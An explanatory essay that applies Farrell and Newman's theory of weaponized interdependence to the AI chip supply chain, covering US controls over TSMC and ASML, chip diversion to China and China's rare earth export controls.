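# Weaponized interdependence and the AI chip supply chain: Farrell and Newman's theory applied to TSMC, ASML and China's rare earths

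## What Farrell and Newman mean by weaponized interdependence

Weaponized interdependence is a state's use of its authority over central points in a global economic network to coerce others. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, political scientists at Johns Hopkins and Georgetown, set out the theory in the journal *International Security* in 2019 and wrote about it for general readers in their 2023 book *Underground Empire*. Mark Leonard of the European Council on Foreign Relations had coined the phrase "weaponizing interdependence" in a 2016 essay, according to Norrlof (2025).

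The 2019 article dealt with bank messages and the internet. Writers on the US-China contest over advanced chips have since applied the theory to the chip industry, because so much of it depends on so few firms. TSMC in Taiwan is the leading foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other firms. ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest chip patterns. China dominates the supply of rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets, polishing materials and other high-technology parts.

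The US and China have each restricted what the other can buy, and each is trying to depend less on the other. If both fully succeeded, the result would be a clean split into US-led and China-led chip supply chains, with neither needing critical inputs from the other. How likely that is depends largely on how hard it is to replace the firms and facilities at the center of the current supply chain.

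### How firms build hubs

Farrell and Newman's argument begins with companies looking for efficiency. They describe a global network as a set of nodes, such as banks or computers, joined by ties that carry money, goods or information. A node's degree is its number of ties. If every node had roughly the same degree, losing any one of them would matter little, but in practice a few have far more ties than the rest. These hubs are firms, facilities or institutions through which an unusually large share of a network's exchanges must pass.

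Network science explains why hubs form partly through preferential attachment, the tendency of newcomers to connect to nodes that already have many ties. In the simplest model, the chance of attracting a newcomer is proportional to the number of ties, so a node with ten ties is five times as likely to attract the next newcomer as a node with two. Network effects also favor well-connected nodes, since a messaging service is more useful to a bank when more other banks use it. Farrell and Newman add learning by doing. A central firm has more partners and sees more information than its rivals, and others connect to it to share in what it learns. In chip manufacturing, learning by doing and economies of scale arguably matter most, because a chip designer gains nothing directly from other designers using the same foundry.

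Once a hub exists, a challenger needs a better product and must also persuade many users to switch at about the same time. Few will want to go first.

The history of SWIFT, the cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks, shows that widespread dependence on one network can develop without anyone intending it. In the early 1970s the First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, was developing its own messaging system. European banks and the bank's American competitors worried about becoming dependent on it, so a group of them founded SWIFT in 1973. About 500 firms in 22 countries used the service in 1977. By 2016 it had some 11,000 member institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. The founding banks and nearly everyone else had come to depend on it, and it was much larger than the system the founders had worried about.

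### Two effects and two conditions

States can exploit a hub in two ways. The *panopticon effect*, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people at the center could watch everybody else, is the power to learn about others from the information that passes through a hub. The *chokepoint effect* is the power to deny or penalize others' access to a hub. Both have precedents. Before the First World War, Britain's central place in trade, finance and insurance gave its planners an unusual view of where strategic goods were going, and they drew up extensive plans to interrupt the flow.

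A state can do this only if it has both physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions able to act, meaning laws and agencies that can make the hub's owner hand over data or turn customers away. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, but the European Union has fragmented financial regulation and no counterpart to the Office of Foreign Assets Control, the US Treasury agency that runs sanctions. A state's institutions can also allow it to obtain data but not to cut off customers, or the reverse.

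Farrell and Newman therefore predict that a state that meets both conditions can use both effects, while a state without access to or control over a hub can use neither. Where the hubs lie in several countries, those countries may have to coordinate, since a target could use any hub left open. Hubs cluster in the rich economies that led the most recent wave of globalization, so Farrell and Newman expect only a handful of powers to benefit, chiefly the United States, but also the EU and increasingly China.

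### SWIFT and the internet

Farrell and Newman call their two case studies a "plausibility probe". They chose the cases because the United States has different institutional powers in each, so the theory predicts different outcomes.

The theory predicts both effects for SWIFT, provided the United States and its allies agree. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked for SWIFT's records. SWIFT refused, saying that it only carried messages, as a telephone company does, and it resisted government pressure for much of the decade. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas, which were especially hard for SWIFT to resist because it kept a mirror copy of its data in Virginia. For years the Treasury secretly used the records to trace terrorist financing. Some Europeans objected once the program became public,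 but the dominant coalition in EU politics accepted it as long as the United States shared what it found.

The chokepoint came into use in 2012. That February, the US Senate Banking Committee adopted language that would have let the government sanction SWIFT for serving Iranian banks. In March the EU, which had its own worries about Iran's nuclear program, prohibited messaging services to the institutions on its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them. Farrell and Newman think the EU probably would not have acted without American pressure, and suspect the United States would have struggled against concerted European opposition.

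The events of 2018 fit the theory less well. The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and threatened to reimpose the restrictions. The EU resisted, but SWIFT still removed key Iranian institutions, saying publicly that it was protecting the stability of the financial system. If the threat of American sanctions was enough, then coordination is less necessary than Farrell and Newman suggest, at least where one government can punish the hub's owner in another way.

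The theory predicts that the United States would use the internet for surveillance but not to exclude adversaries. About 97 percent of intercontinental internet traffic runs through roughly 300 cables, and a great deal of the world's data passes through the servers of a few American companies. Under the PRISM program, the National Security Agency collected data from those companies using legal powers to compel them. It also copied traffic in bulk from the telecommunications firms that run the internet's backbone. "This is a home game for us," its former director Michael Hayden said. Washington did not try to cut adversaries off, and even wrote exceptions into its sanctions so that technology companies could keep serving users in Iran.

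Farrell and Newman give two reasons for this restraint. The government had few legal tools for ordering internet firms to exclude anyone, and successive administrations believed that an open internet served American interests. Only the first reason tests the theory's second condition, and the two reasons are hard to separate in this case because a government that does not want to close a network has little reason to build the institutions for doing so.

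Farrell and Newman mention chips only in passing in their 2019 paper. They note that the US decision to exclude the Chinese telecommunications firm ZTE from supply chains seems to have led Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chip manufacturers, which fits their general warning that targets will respond. In a footnote, they cite a news report about Huawei's suppliers as anecdotal evidence that supply chains work in a similar way. Applying the theory to TSMC or ASML therefore extends it beyond the cases they examined.

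### An illustration with six chip designers

To illustrate the structural claim, suppose six firms design chips and all rely on one foundry, which buys its machines from one supplier. Now suppose the six firms can instead order from any of four interchangeable foundries, each making a quarter of the chips, and all four foundries buy their machines from that same supplier.

| Node removed | One foundry | Four interchangeable foundries |
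|---|---|---|
| One designer | The other five carry on | The other five carry on |
| One foundry | All six designers lose production | All six keep a manufacturer; the three remaining foundries must each make a third more to replace the lost output |
| The machine supplier | The foundry runs the machines it has but cannot expand or replace them | All four foundries face the same limit |

Every foundry in this example has seven ties, six to designers and one to the machine supplier. The single foundry is a chokepoint, but the four foundries in the second network are not, because designers can switch among them. A hub has coercive value when others have no way around it, and a count of ties can miss that. The machine supplier in the second network has only four ties, fewer than any foundry, but it is the only company the others cannot do without.

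The prediction about coordination follows too. In the first network, a government that wants to cut off one designer needs jurisdiction over the single foundry. In the second, if the four foundries are in four countries, all four governments must agree. If one refuses, the foundry in its country can still supply the designer, because it makes a quarter of the chips and the designer needs only a sixth.

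But whoever has authority over the machine supplier can tell all four foundries to drop the designer or lose their machines. Beaumier and Cartwright (2024), in *Cross-Network Weaponization in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, base their account of the real industry on this kind of link. They treat chips as four connected networks (design, materials, production equipment and assembled chips) and argue that a state can use its position in one to force action in another. Both of the 2019 conditions still apply, but they are more demanding. The two networks must be centralized and connected, and the state's laws must reach firms abroad.

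### What the theory is not

Farrell and Newman distinguish their account from two older ideas about economic power. The first is market power, the leverage a state has because foreigners want to sell to its consumers. By that measure, the United States should have only moderate power in chips. Beaumier and Cartwright put its share of world trade in assembled semiconductors at 13 percent in 2019, compared with 53 percent for China. Yet by patent citations, the United States is by far the most central country in chip design.

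The other is dependence between two countries, where one needs a good from the other and has no substitute supplier. Drezner argues in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2021) that a country can leave a bilateral relationship more easily than a system that all its other partners also use. This distinguishes bilateral dependence from network power, though the two can look similar because the victim lacks an alternative in both cases. When SWIFT disconnected Iran's banks, they lost a channel to banks everywhere, including those in countries that had no dispute with Iran. Farrell and Newman argue that if the United States and the EU had been able to close only their own markets, their targets could easily have turned to other financial partners.

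The theory mostly does not apply to trade in commodities with many sellers and no shared infrastructure. The oil market, for example, has too many suppliers to have a single point of control.

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose *Power and Interdependence* shaped the liberal view of the subject, expected asymmetries to diminish as new connections filled the gaps in the network. They granted that the United States looked like a hub as a "first approximation", but they saw several possible hubs. Liberal scholars have also stressed that dependence tends to be reciprocal, so a state that attacks its partners damages itself. Farrell and Newman reply that key networks have become more centralized, and that this benefits some states to the lasting detriment of others. Part of the dispute is over timing. Farrell and Newman claim that networks resist change in the "short to medium term" and accept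 that states will leave once the harms of staying outweigh the benefits, but they do not say how many years that takes.

### The book and the critics

*Underground Empire* uses the theory to tell a history of American power. Companies laid the cables and built the payment systems for profit, and the US government later found that it could use them against both rivals and allies. E-International Relations' *Review* (2025) stresses that the book objects to the United States having too much of this power, rather than telling a story of American decline, and warns that each use speeds up the erosion of the US position. Farrell and Newman therefore urge restraint, which Shearing (2023), in *America’s accidental control of the global economy*, considers unlikely.

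The term's meaning loosened as the idea spread. Under Drezner's broader definition, weaponized interdependence exists wherever an actor's place in an embedded network gives it the means to win "a bargaining advantage" against the other members. The actor can be a company or activist group as well as a state, and it need not use the opportunity. Drezner warns against attaching the word "weaponized" to everything, and Farrell and Newman complain in *Weaponized Interdependence and Networked Coercion*, the closing chapter of the same 2021 volume, that the term has come to refer to many different forms of economic pressure. The narrower definition, a state using its authority over a hub, is more useful for chips because anyone who applies it must name the hub and the legal power. Drezner also cautions that control of a network makes coercion more likely to be tried but does not guarantee that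 the target gives in, which holds under either definition.

Gjesvik (2022) raises a more serious objection in *Private infrastructure in weaponized interdependence*, which argues that the theory takes for granted that states can direct the companies that own the hubs. The evidence comes from two generations of submarine cables. A consortium of 48 telecommunications providers, many of them fully or partly state-owned, built the transatlantic cable TAT-14, which entered service in 2001. By the time it closed in December 2020, companies such as Google, Facebook and Amazon were paying for much of the new cable construction. The two generations of networks look about equally centralized, but Gjesvik finds that governments have much less authority over the new owners, who have more market power, weaker informal ties to the state and interests of their own.

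Farrell and Newman acknowledge in their 2021 chapter that the original framework did not really account for the agency of companies. The theory can accommodate this by treating a firm's ability to resist as part of the second condition, but that condition can then change while the network stays the same. SWIFT, for example, turned down the Financial Action Task Force in 1992 but complied with the Treasury less than ten years later, although its central position in the network had not changed.

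## How the United States gained control over advanced chipmaking

TSMC is Taiwanese and ASML is Dutch, so the United States seems to lack the first requirement of Farrell and Newman's theory, jurisdiction over the hub. For TSMC, American regulators claimed authority over goods that foreign factories make with American tools. For ASML, they mostly relied on persuading the Dutch government, and Congress is now considering a bill that would compel cooperation.

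### From design software to data center

By most estimates, the American company Nvidia made over 80 percent of AI chip sales in 2025. It designs its processors but has no factories to make them. Its engineers depend on specialized design software, and three suppliers held about three-quarters of the market for this software in 2024, according to the research firm TrendForce. Two of them, Synopsys and Cadence, are American, and the third, Siemens EDA, is a German-owned business that grew out of an American one.

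The finished design goes to TSMC, which had about 70 percent of world foundry revenue in mid-2025, according to TrendForce, and a larger share of the most advanced work. Samsung and Intel are the nearest alternatives. TSMC builds each chip in layers on a silicon wafer, using light to print a pattern for each layer and then etching it. The processor is then packaged with high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and other firms assemble the packaged chips into servers.

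ASML's machines do the printing. The smallest feature that a machine can print in one exposure follows a formula that ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 calls the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how well the optics gather and focus light, and k₁ depends on the rest of the process. If k₁ is 0.3, the best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use 193-nanometer light and an aperture of 1.35, can print features as small as about 43 nanometers. A standard EUV machine, with 13.5-nanometer light and an aperture of 0.33, can print features of about 12 nanometers. A chipmaker without EUV can still print fine patterns by splitting each one over several DUV exposures, but every extra exposure adds cost and more chances for error.

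ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. It recorded sales of 48 in 2025, along with 279 DUV machines, according to ASML's *Financial performance*. Japan's Nikon and Canon compete with it only in DUV. Three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, supply many of the machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip, and no leading foundry works without them.

### How an American rule reaches a Taiwanese factory

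US export law applies to goods more than to companies. It covers goods in the United States, goods of American origin anywhere, and foreign goods in which American content exceeds a set share of the value, usually 25 percent. The foreign direct product rule extends it to goods made abroad that come directly from specified US technology or software, or from a plant whose essential equipment does. If such a good is going to a destination or customer that the rule names, its maker needs a license from BIS, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, even if neither the maker nor the good has ever been in the United States.

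The case of Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications gear, showed why the second route, through the factory's equipment, mattered. In May 2019 BIS put Huawei on its Entity List, so suppliers needed a license to send it anything that US law covered. TSMC kept making Huawei's chips because their American content fell below the threshold. In May 2020 BIS rewrote the foreign direct product rule to cover chips that Huawei designed and foreign foundries made with American equipment. TSMC then stopped taking new orders from Huawei, although Huawei had provided about 14 percent of its revenue in 2019. In August BIS extended the rule to chips that other companies designed, so that Huawei could not buy ready-made ones instead. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in September.

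Farrell describes how the United States applied the rule first to Huawei, then to Russia, and then to China's access to advanced AI chips. The October 2022 controls applied it based on a chip's performance and destination, regardless of the customer. Nvidia could no longer ship its best processors from Taiwan to China without a license, and Chinese designers could not order equivalent ones from TSMC. BIS also restricted American citizens and residents from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories, regardless of where the factories' equipment came from.

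Farrell and Newman's original prediction, that countries may have to coordinate when hubs lie in several of them, fits this case poorly. The United States did not need a Taiwanese law to cut off Huawei, and Huawei could not turn to Samsung in South Korea because Samsung's factories use the same American machines. Beaumier and Cartwright's account fits better, because it holds that a state can use its position in production equipment to control manufacturing. A foundry that defied BIS would have risked losing access to new machines, spare parts and software. However, Taiwan also depends on the United States for its security, so its government had strong reasons to cooperate. The case therefore cannot show whether the legal threat would have worked against an unwilling government.

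The theory may also have influenced the policy. Farrell notes that Chris Miller's *Chip War* quotes a senior official whose words suggest that the idea of weaponized interdependence played some role in the first Trump administration's thinking. If so, the chip controls are a less independent test of the theory than the earlier history of SWIFT.

### Why ASML required Dutch consent

In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government stopped ASML from making its first sale of an EUV machine to China (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026). The United States could not easily have blocked the sale directly. Reuters reported in January 2020 that the Commerce Department had checked whether American parts made up more than 25 percent of the machine's value and found they did not. The machines contain essential American technology, including a light source from ASML's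 subsidiary in San Diego, but the foreign direct product rule did not yet cover this kind of sale.

Chinese chipmakers turned to DUV machines, which were harder to control because the Japanese company Nikon also makes the advanced type and could have supplied them despite a Dutch ban. The United States therefore negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments, and both introduced controls in 2023. Chinese customers bought heavily in the meantime. Their share of ASML's revenue rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third, according to Caixin Global (2026).

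| ASML machine | Sales to China |
|---|---|
| EUV | ASML has never shipped one |
| Newer immersion DUV (NXT:2000i and later) | Require a Dutch license since September 2023; ASML expected no approvals from 2024 |
| Older immersion DUV (NXT:1970i and 1980i) | Require a Dutch license since September 2024; ASML still sells them for less advanced factories |
| Dry DUV | Mostly still on sale, apart from restrictions on particular customers |

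Immersion machines put a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. In October 2023, the US restricted shipments of the older immersion models to advanced Chinese factories, and the Dutch government took over the licensing a year later. China still accounted for 29.1 percent of ASML's sales in 2025, down from 36.1 percent in 2024.

This history fits the prediction about coordination much better. Over four years, the United States secured the cooperation of two governments that each had companies to protect, and it settled for partial controls. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), attributes the slow pace partly to European countries issuing their own export licenses and to the EU having no equivalent of BIS. Its claim that the Netherlands and Japan cannot impose controls beyond those of the Wassenaar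 Arrangement, an international agreement on exports with military uses, is too strong, since both countries' 2023 restrictions on DUV machines went beyond the arrangement.

The United States has since given itself more legal power over foreign toolmakers. In December 2024, BIS created foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment but exempted equipment from the Netherlands, Japan and some other countries. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply US controls to their companies' equipment, according to *Roundup* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency.

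The bill would cover immersion DUV machines throughout China and all facilities run by five Chinese companies, including Huawei and the foundry SMIC, according to the sponsors' summary from Senate Democrats. Its ban on servicing may matter as much as its ban on sales. About 95 percent of the machines ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, so a sales ban alone would leave many machines working. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* adds that no later president could lift these controls alone.

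The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act on April 22, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). By late November, Congress was negotiating whether to attach it to the annual defense bill, and it had not become law by early December. Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that if it passed, the Netherlands would ask the US administration "to not enforce it", according to Stan's *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (2026). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has argued that limiting sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument could still be right.

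If the act passes and ASML complies over Dutch objections, the United States will appear to have coordinated with its allies more by choice than out of necessity. ASML would probably comply because it needs American components, but it has not yet had to choose between conflicting orders from the two governments.

### What the United States can learn from foundries

A foundry knows what its customers are making and in what quantities, often months before a product goes on sale. During the 2021 chip shortage, the Biden administration asked TSMC and other companies for data on inventories, demand and deliveries. Farrell and Newman's *Underground Empire* describes the request as voluntary only in form. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said she did not want to compel anyone, but that if companies refused, "they'll leave me no choice." According to the book, the administration was prepared to invoke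 the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry in the name of national defense, and the data would have exposed details of TSMC's customers' businesses.

This episode is weaker evidence of the panopticon effect than the Treasury's use of SWIFT records. The stated purpose was to find bottlenecks, and TSMC said when it responded that it had not disclosed data on individual customers. The episode does show that American officials recognized how much information a foundry holds and were willing to threaten a foreign one to obtain it.

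BIS later made foundries responsible for checking their customers. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a processor made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI chip, four years after TSMC stopped supplying Huawei. The processor matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese designer that denied dealing with Huawei. In January 2025 BIS told foundries to presume that certain advanced chips were restricted AI processors unless the designer was approved or other evidence showed otherwise. To ship such chips, a foundry must now establish who designed them and what they contain, so enforcing the chokepoint also produces information about chips and their designers.

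### The rule of November 19, 2026

A Chinese company can use chips it doesn't own by renting computing power over the internet, for example from a data center in Malaysia. On November 19, 2026, BIS issued a rule that it said was meant to stop companies from using such arrangements to get around the limits on physical shipments (BIS, 2026).

The rule requires a license to send advanced AI chips to any data center abroad if the sender knows that the center will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work among data centers networked to act as one.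 The rule also covers centers that begin serving such customers after receiving their chips, and centers already serving them above the threshold have 90 days to get a license.

To calculate a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on, and uses the highest result. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

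990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

The H100 runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so its TPP, the product of speed and bit length, is the same for both. About 760 H100s would therefore reach the threshold, as would roughly 330 of Nvidia's later B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each. Including their share of the servers' other parts, 760 H100s draw about a megawatt, while the largest AI data centers draw hundreds of megawatts. The rule thus counts some clusters as "significant" that are small by the industry's standards.

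The rule also requires licenses to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS sees a risk that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying American-headquartered companies are exempt, but exporters must report the shipments. BIS also formally withdrew most of a January 2025 rule that would have required licenses for AI chips worldwide, but kept the foreign direct product rule's worldwide scope for those chips.

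In the theory's terms, the rule makes data centers another place where the United States can deny access and gives their operators a reason to find out who ultimately owns their customers. The rule also relies on institutions under some strain. CSIS reports that BIS has lost many experienced staff, including people who negotiated earlier agreements with allies. According to BIS's own announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

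### Chips that reach China anyway

*No Red Flags*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that enough restricted Nvidia chips to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). If each chip draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, that is around a million chips.

SemiAnalysis compares the number of chips leaving factories with the number it can find in data centers outside China, and supports this comparison with trade statistics. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending there. Much of the gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. The gap shows that servers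 reach China through other countries, but the customs category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. SemiAnalysis uses prices to distinguish these from restricted AI servers. Servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000, which is far too high for most ordinary servers.

Public data support a smaller figure than the headline estimate. SemiAnalysis counts at least $11 billion of suspect trade in 2026. At $400,000 per server, that would be 27,500 servers with eight AI chips each, or 220,000 chips. They would draw about a third of a gigawatt, roughly a fifth of the estimated total. The rest depends on earlier years, on re-exports from the United States, which SemiAnalysis believes are the largest source, and on private data that outsiders cannot check. Since January 2026 BIS has considered licenses for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case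 by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), so some expensive servers may have been legal, and high prices do not prove smuggling. Large-scale diversion is very likely, but the exact figure is much less certain.

SemiAnalysis points out that Chinese companies can also gain access without diversion, by legally building data centers in the United States and using them from abroad. The new rule does seem to be affecting the Southeast Asian route. SemiAnalysis cites a Korean press report that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four countries there.

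### China's own chips and machines

The controls have also failed to stop China from making advanced chips, though they have made it harder. Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and IO+ reports that over 300 are thought to be running in Chinese factories. Their engineers can produce Huawei's Ascend AI chips without EUV by exposing each wafer several times, but this costs more and produces more defective chips. TechInsights concluded in December 2025 that SMIC had made a new Huawei phone processor with its densest process yet. That process still fell short of the 5-nanometer process TSMC had used in volume since 2020.

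For AI chips, TPP roughly measures the gap. Huawei's published specification for the Ascend 950, its 2026 design, is 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 8,000 TPP. That is less than a quarter of the TPP of Nvidia's B200, which went on sale earlier. Huawei compensates by connecting very large numbers of chips, which uses more electricity and requires SMIC to make more chips.

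China has made the least progress in lithography. In December 2025 it began requiring chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers, but CSIS estimates that domestic production meets only about 1 percent of lithography needs, so factories have to meet the quota mainly with other kinds of tools. Chinese firms are also getting more out of the machines they already own, and Tom's Hardware mentions reports of gray-market upgrades to older DUV models.

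Reuters reported the same month that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. It could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government aimed to reach that stage by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

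## How China built its own controls over critical minerals

While Chinese companies looked for ways to replace foreign chipmaking machines, their government built export controls over minerals that foreign companies need. Rare earths are the best-known example. Despite the name, most of them are fairly plentiful, and China's control of the supply depends less on mining the ore than on processing it.

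### Where China's hold lies

Rare earths occur in the same ores and are hard to separate because they are chemically so similar. A refinery turns the mixed ore into individual oxides. Other plants turn the oxides into metals, then alloy powders, and finally magnets, which make up about 95 percent of rare earth consumption by value.

China's share of production rises at each stage from mining to magnets. In 2024 it mined 60 percent of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91 percent and made 94 percent of sintered permanent magnets, according to *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA). A new mine elsewhere does little to reduce magnet buyers' dependence on China if its ore still goes there for processing. Few companies outside China make the casting, pressing and electrolysis equipment that a new plant needs, and orders can take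 years to arrive.

Government policy did much to create this position. China began promoting rare earth mining in 1975, refunded export taxes from 1985 and barred foreigners from owning mines in 1990, according to *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025). Low wages, lax environmental rules and economies of scale also helped. China's share of world output rose from 27 percent in 1990 to over 90 percent by 2008, while processing plants in France and Japan closed.

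Chipmakers use some of the minerals that China controls. They make radio and power chips from gallium compounds, add germanium to silicon transistors, and use tungsten to connect transistors to the wiring above them. China produces nearly all of the world's primary gallium.

Rare earths mostly reach chip factories in machines and materials. Rare-earth magnets drive the motors that position wafers in lithography machines, and yttrium oxide protects the inside of etching machines from plasma. Some rare earths go into sputtering targets, pieces of material that a machine bombards to deposit a thin film on a wafer. *Announcement No.18 of 2025*, from China's Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM), lists such targets partly under the customs heading for chipmaking machines and their parts.

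### From informal pressure to licensing

In July 2010 China cut its rare earth export quota for the second half of the year by 72 percent. That September, a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard vessels in disputed waters, and Japan detained the captain. Reports spread that China had stopped shipping rare earths to Japan, but China announced no embargo. Farrell describes China's methods in this period as informal, relying on unexplained delays and blockages, and notes that some observers doubted there were any systematic restrictions.

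Rare earth prices rose 10- to 45-fold, depending on the element. The quota cut came before the collision, so the dispute with Japan cannot explain the whole increase. In 2014 the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against the quotas, rejecting China's argument that it was conserving a natural resource. China replaced them with export licenses in 2015. It has since justified its mineral controls on national security grounds, which are harder to challenge at the WTO.

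The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, gave China's government a single framework for licenses and lists of restricted customers. It also let the government penalize violators abroad and retaliate against countries that abuse their own export controls. China introduced its main mineral controls from 2023 onward.

| In force from | Control | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licenses for gallium and germanium | All countries |
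| December 2023 | Licenses for more graphite products; ban on exporting technology for separating rare earths | All countries |
| September 2024 | Licenses for antimony | All countries |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | United States |
| February 2025 | Licenses for tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium | All countries |
| April 2025 | Licenses for seven rare earths and magnets containing some of them | All countries |
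| October to December 2025 (planned) | Five more rare earths, processing equipment and technology, and some goods made abroad | All countries |

China announced the December 2024 ban a day after the United States tightened its chip controls, and *China bans exports to U.S. of key high-tech materials* (Kurtenbach, 2024) describes it as retaliation. The ban also applied to companies in other countries that passed the minerals on to American buyers. Thomson Reuters' *China export ban of critical minerals to the US* notes that earlier Chinese export rules had no such broad ban on re-exports.

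China introduced the April 2025 licensing system two days after new American tariffs but applied it to every country. It covers samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. If customs officials question a declaration, they hold the goods until they have an answer, so even an exporter with a valid license can face delays.

### The rules of October 2025

On October 9, 2025, the ministry issued six announcements on rare earths, batteries and superhard materials. Ten days earlier, the United States had extended its restrictions on listed companies to their subsidiaries. A ministry spokesman cited both that change and the risk of diversion, according to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025).

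One announcement added holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium to the licensing list. Project Blue's *China's Ministry of Commerce announces enhanced export controls on rare earths* points out that the only rare earths with significant commercial uses left uncontrolled were lanthanum, cerium, praseodymium and neodymium. Chipmakers could still buy cerium oxide for polishing wafers. Leaving neodymium off the list mattered less, because many high-performance neodymium magnets also contain dysprosium or terbium, which were controlled.

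The most ambitious part was *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), in which China claimed authority over goods made outside the mainland, including in Taiwan. From December 1, 2025, a foreign company would have needed a Chinese license to export certain magnets, sputtering targets and parts containing magnets if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. It would also have needed a license for listed items made abroad with Chinese mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling technology, regardless of their Chinese content.

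The 0.1 percent threshold is low. If a $500 motor contained $10 worth of Chinese dysprosium, the dysprosium would be 2 percent of the motor's value, or 20 times the threshold. In a $40,000 car, the same dysprosium would be 0.025 percent of the value, which is below the threshold. A $200 million lithography machine would reach the threshold only if it contained $200,000 worth of controlled rare earths. The rule might therefore cover a machine's spare motors but not the finished machine.

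How far the notice reached beyond components is unclear. Its list names magnets, targets and "parts, components, and modules". But suppliers must also give their customers a declaration, which extends the 0.1 percent test to any product that can be used independently. On that reading, many more finished goods would need licenses.

Under the notice, the ministry would decide case by case on exports for developing or producing logic chips at 14 nanometers or below and memory chips with at least 256 layers, for the equipment and materials used to make those chips, and for AI research with potential military uses. The notice ruled out, in principle, exports to foreign militaries and to companies on China's control lists, including subsidiaries at least half owned by those companies.

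A companion notice protected China's lead in processing. The notice required licenses to export technology for mining, refining, magnet making and recycling, and for setting up or repairing production lines, according to ChemRadar's *China Imposes a Series of Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025). Chinese citizens also needed permission to give such projects abroad substantial help. Another announcement covered furnaces, presses and chemicals used in processing. China suspended the October measures that November and has extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April licensing system remains in force.

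### How closely China copied the United States

Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) identifies Chinese versions of three American rules: the rule covering foreign goods with enough domestic content, the foreign direct product rule, and the rule covering subsidiaries of listed companies.

| | United States | China, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
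| Domestic content in foreign-made goods | Usually more than 25 percent of value | At least 0.1 percent of value, for listed rare earth items |
| Foreign goods made with domestic technology | Direct products of specified technology or software, or of plants whose essential equipment is such a product | Rare earth items made with Chinese mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling technology |
| Destinations | Those named in each rule | Everywhere outside China |
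| Advanced chips | Performance limits on chips, and special controls on factories making logic chips at 16/14 nanometers or below | Case-by-case review for logic chips at 14 nanometers or below |
| Subsidiaries | At least 50 percent owned by listed companies | At least 50 percent owned by listed companies |
| Help from citizens | Restricted for advanced Chinese chip factories | Restricted for foreign rare earth processing |

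The American rule can cover a chip merely because of the machines that made it. China's similarly worded rule does not reach that far, even if the machines contain Chinese magnets. To affect a foundry, China would mostly have to deny parts and materials to the foundry or its toolmakers.

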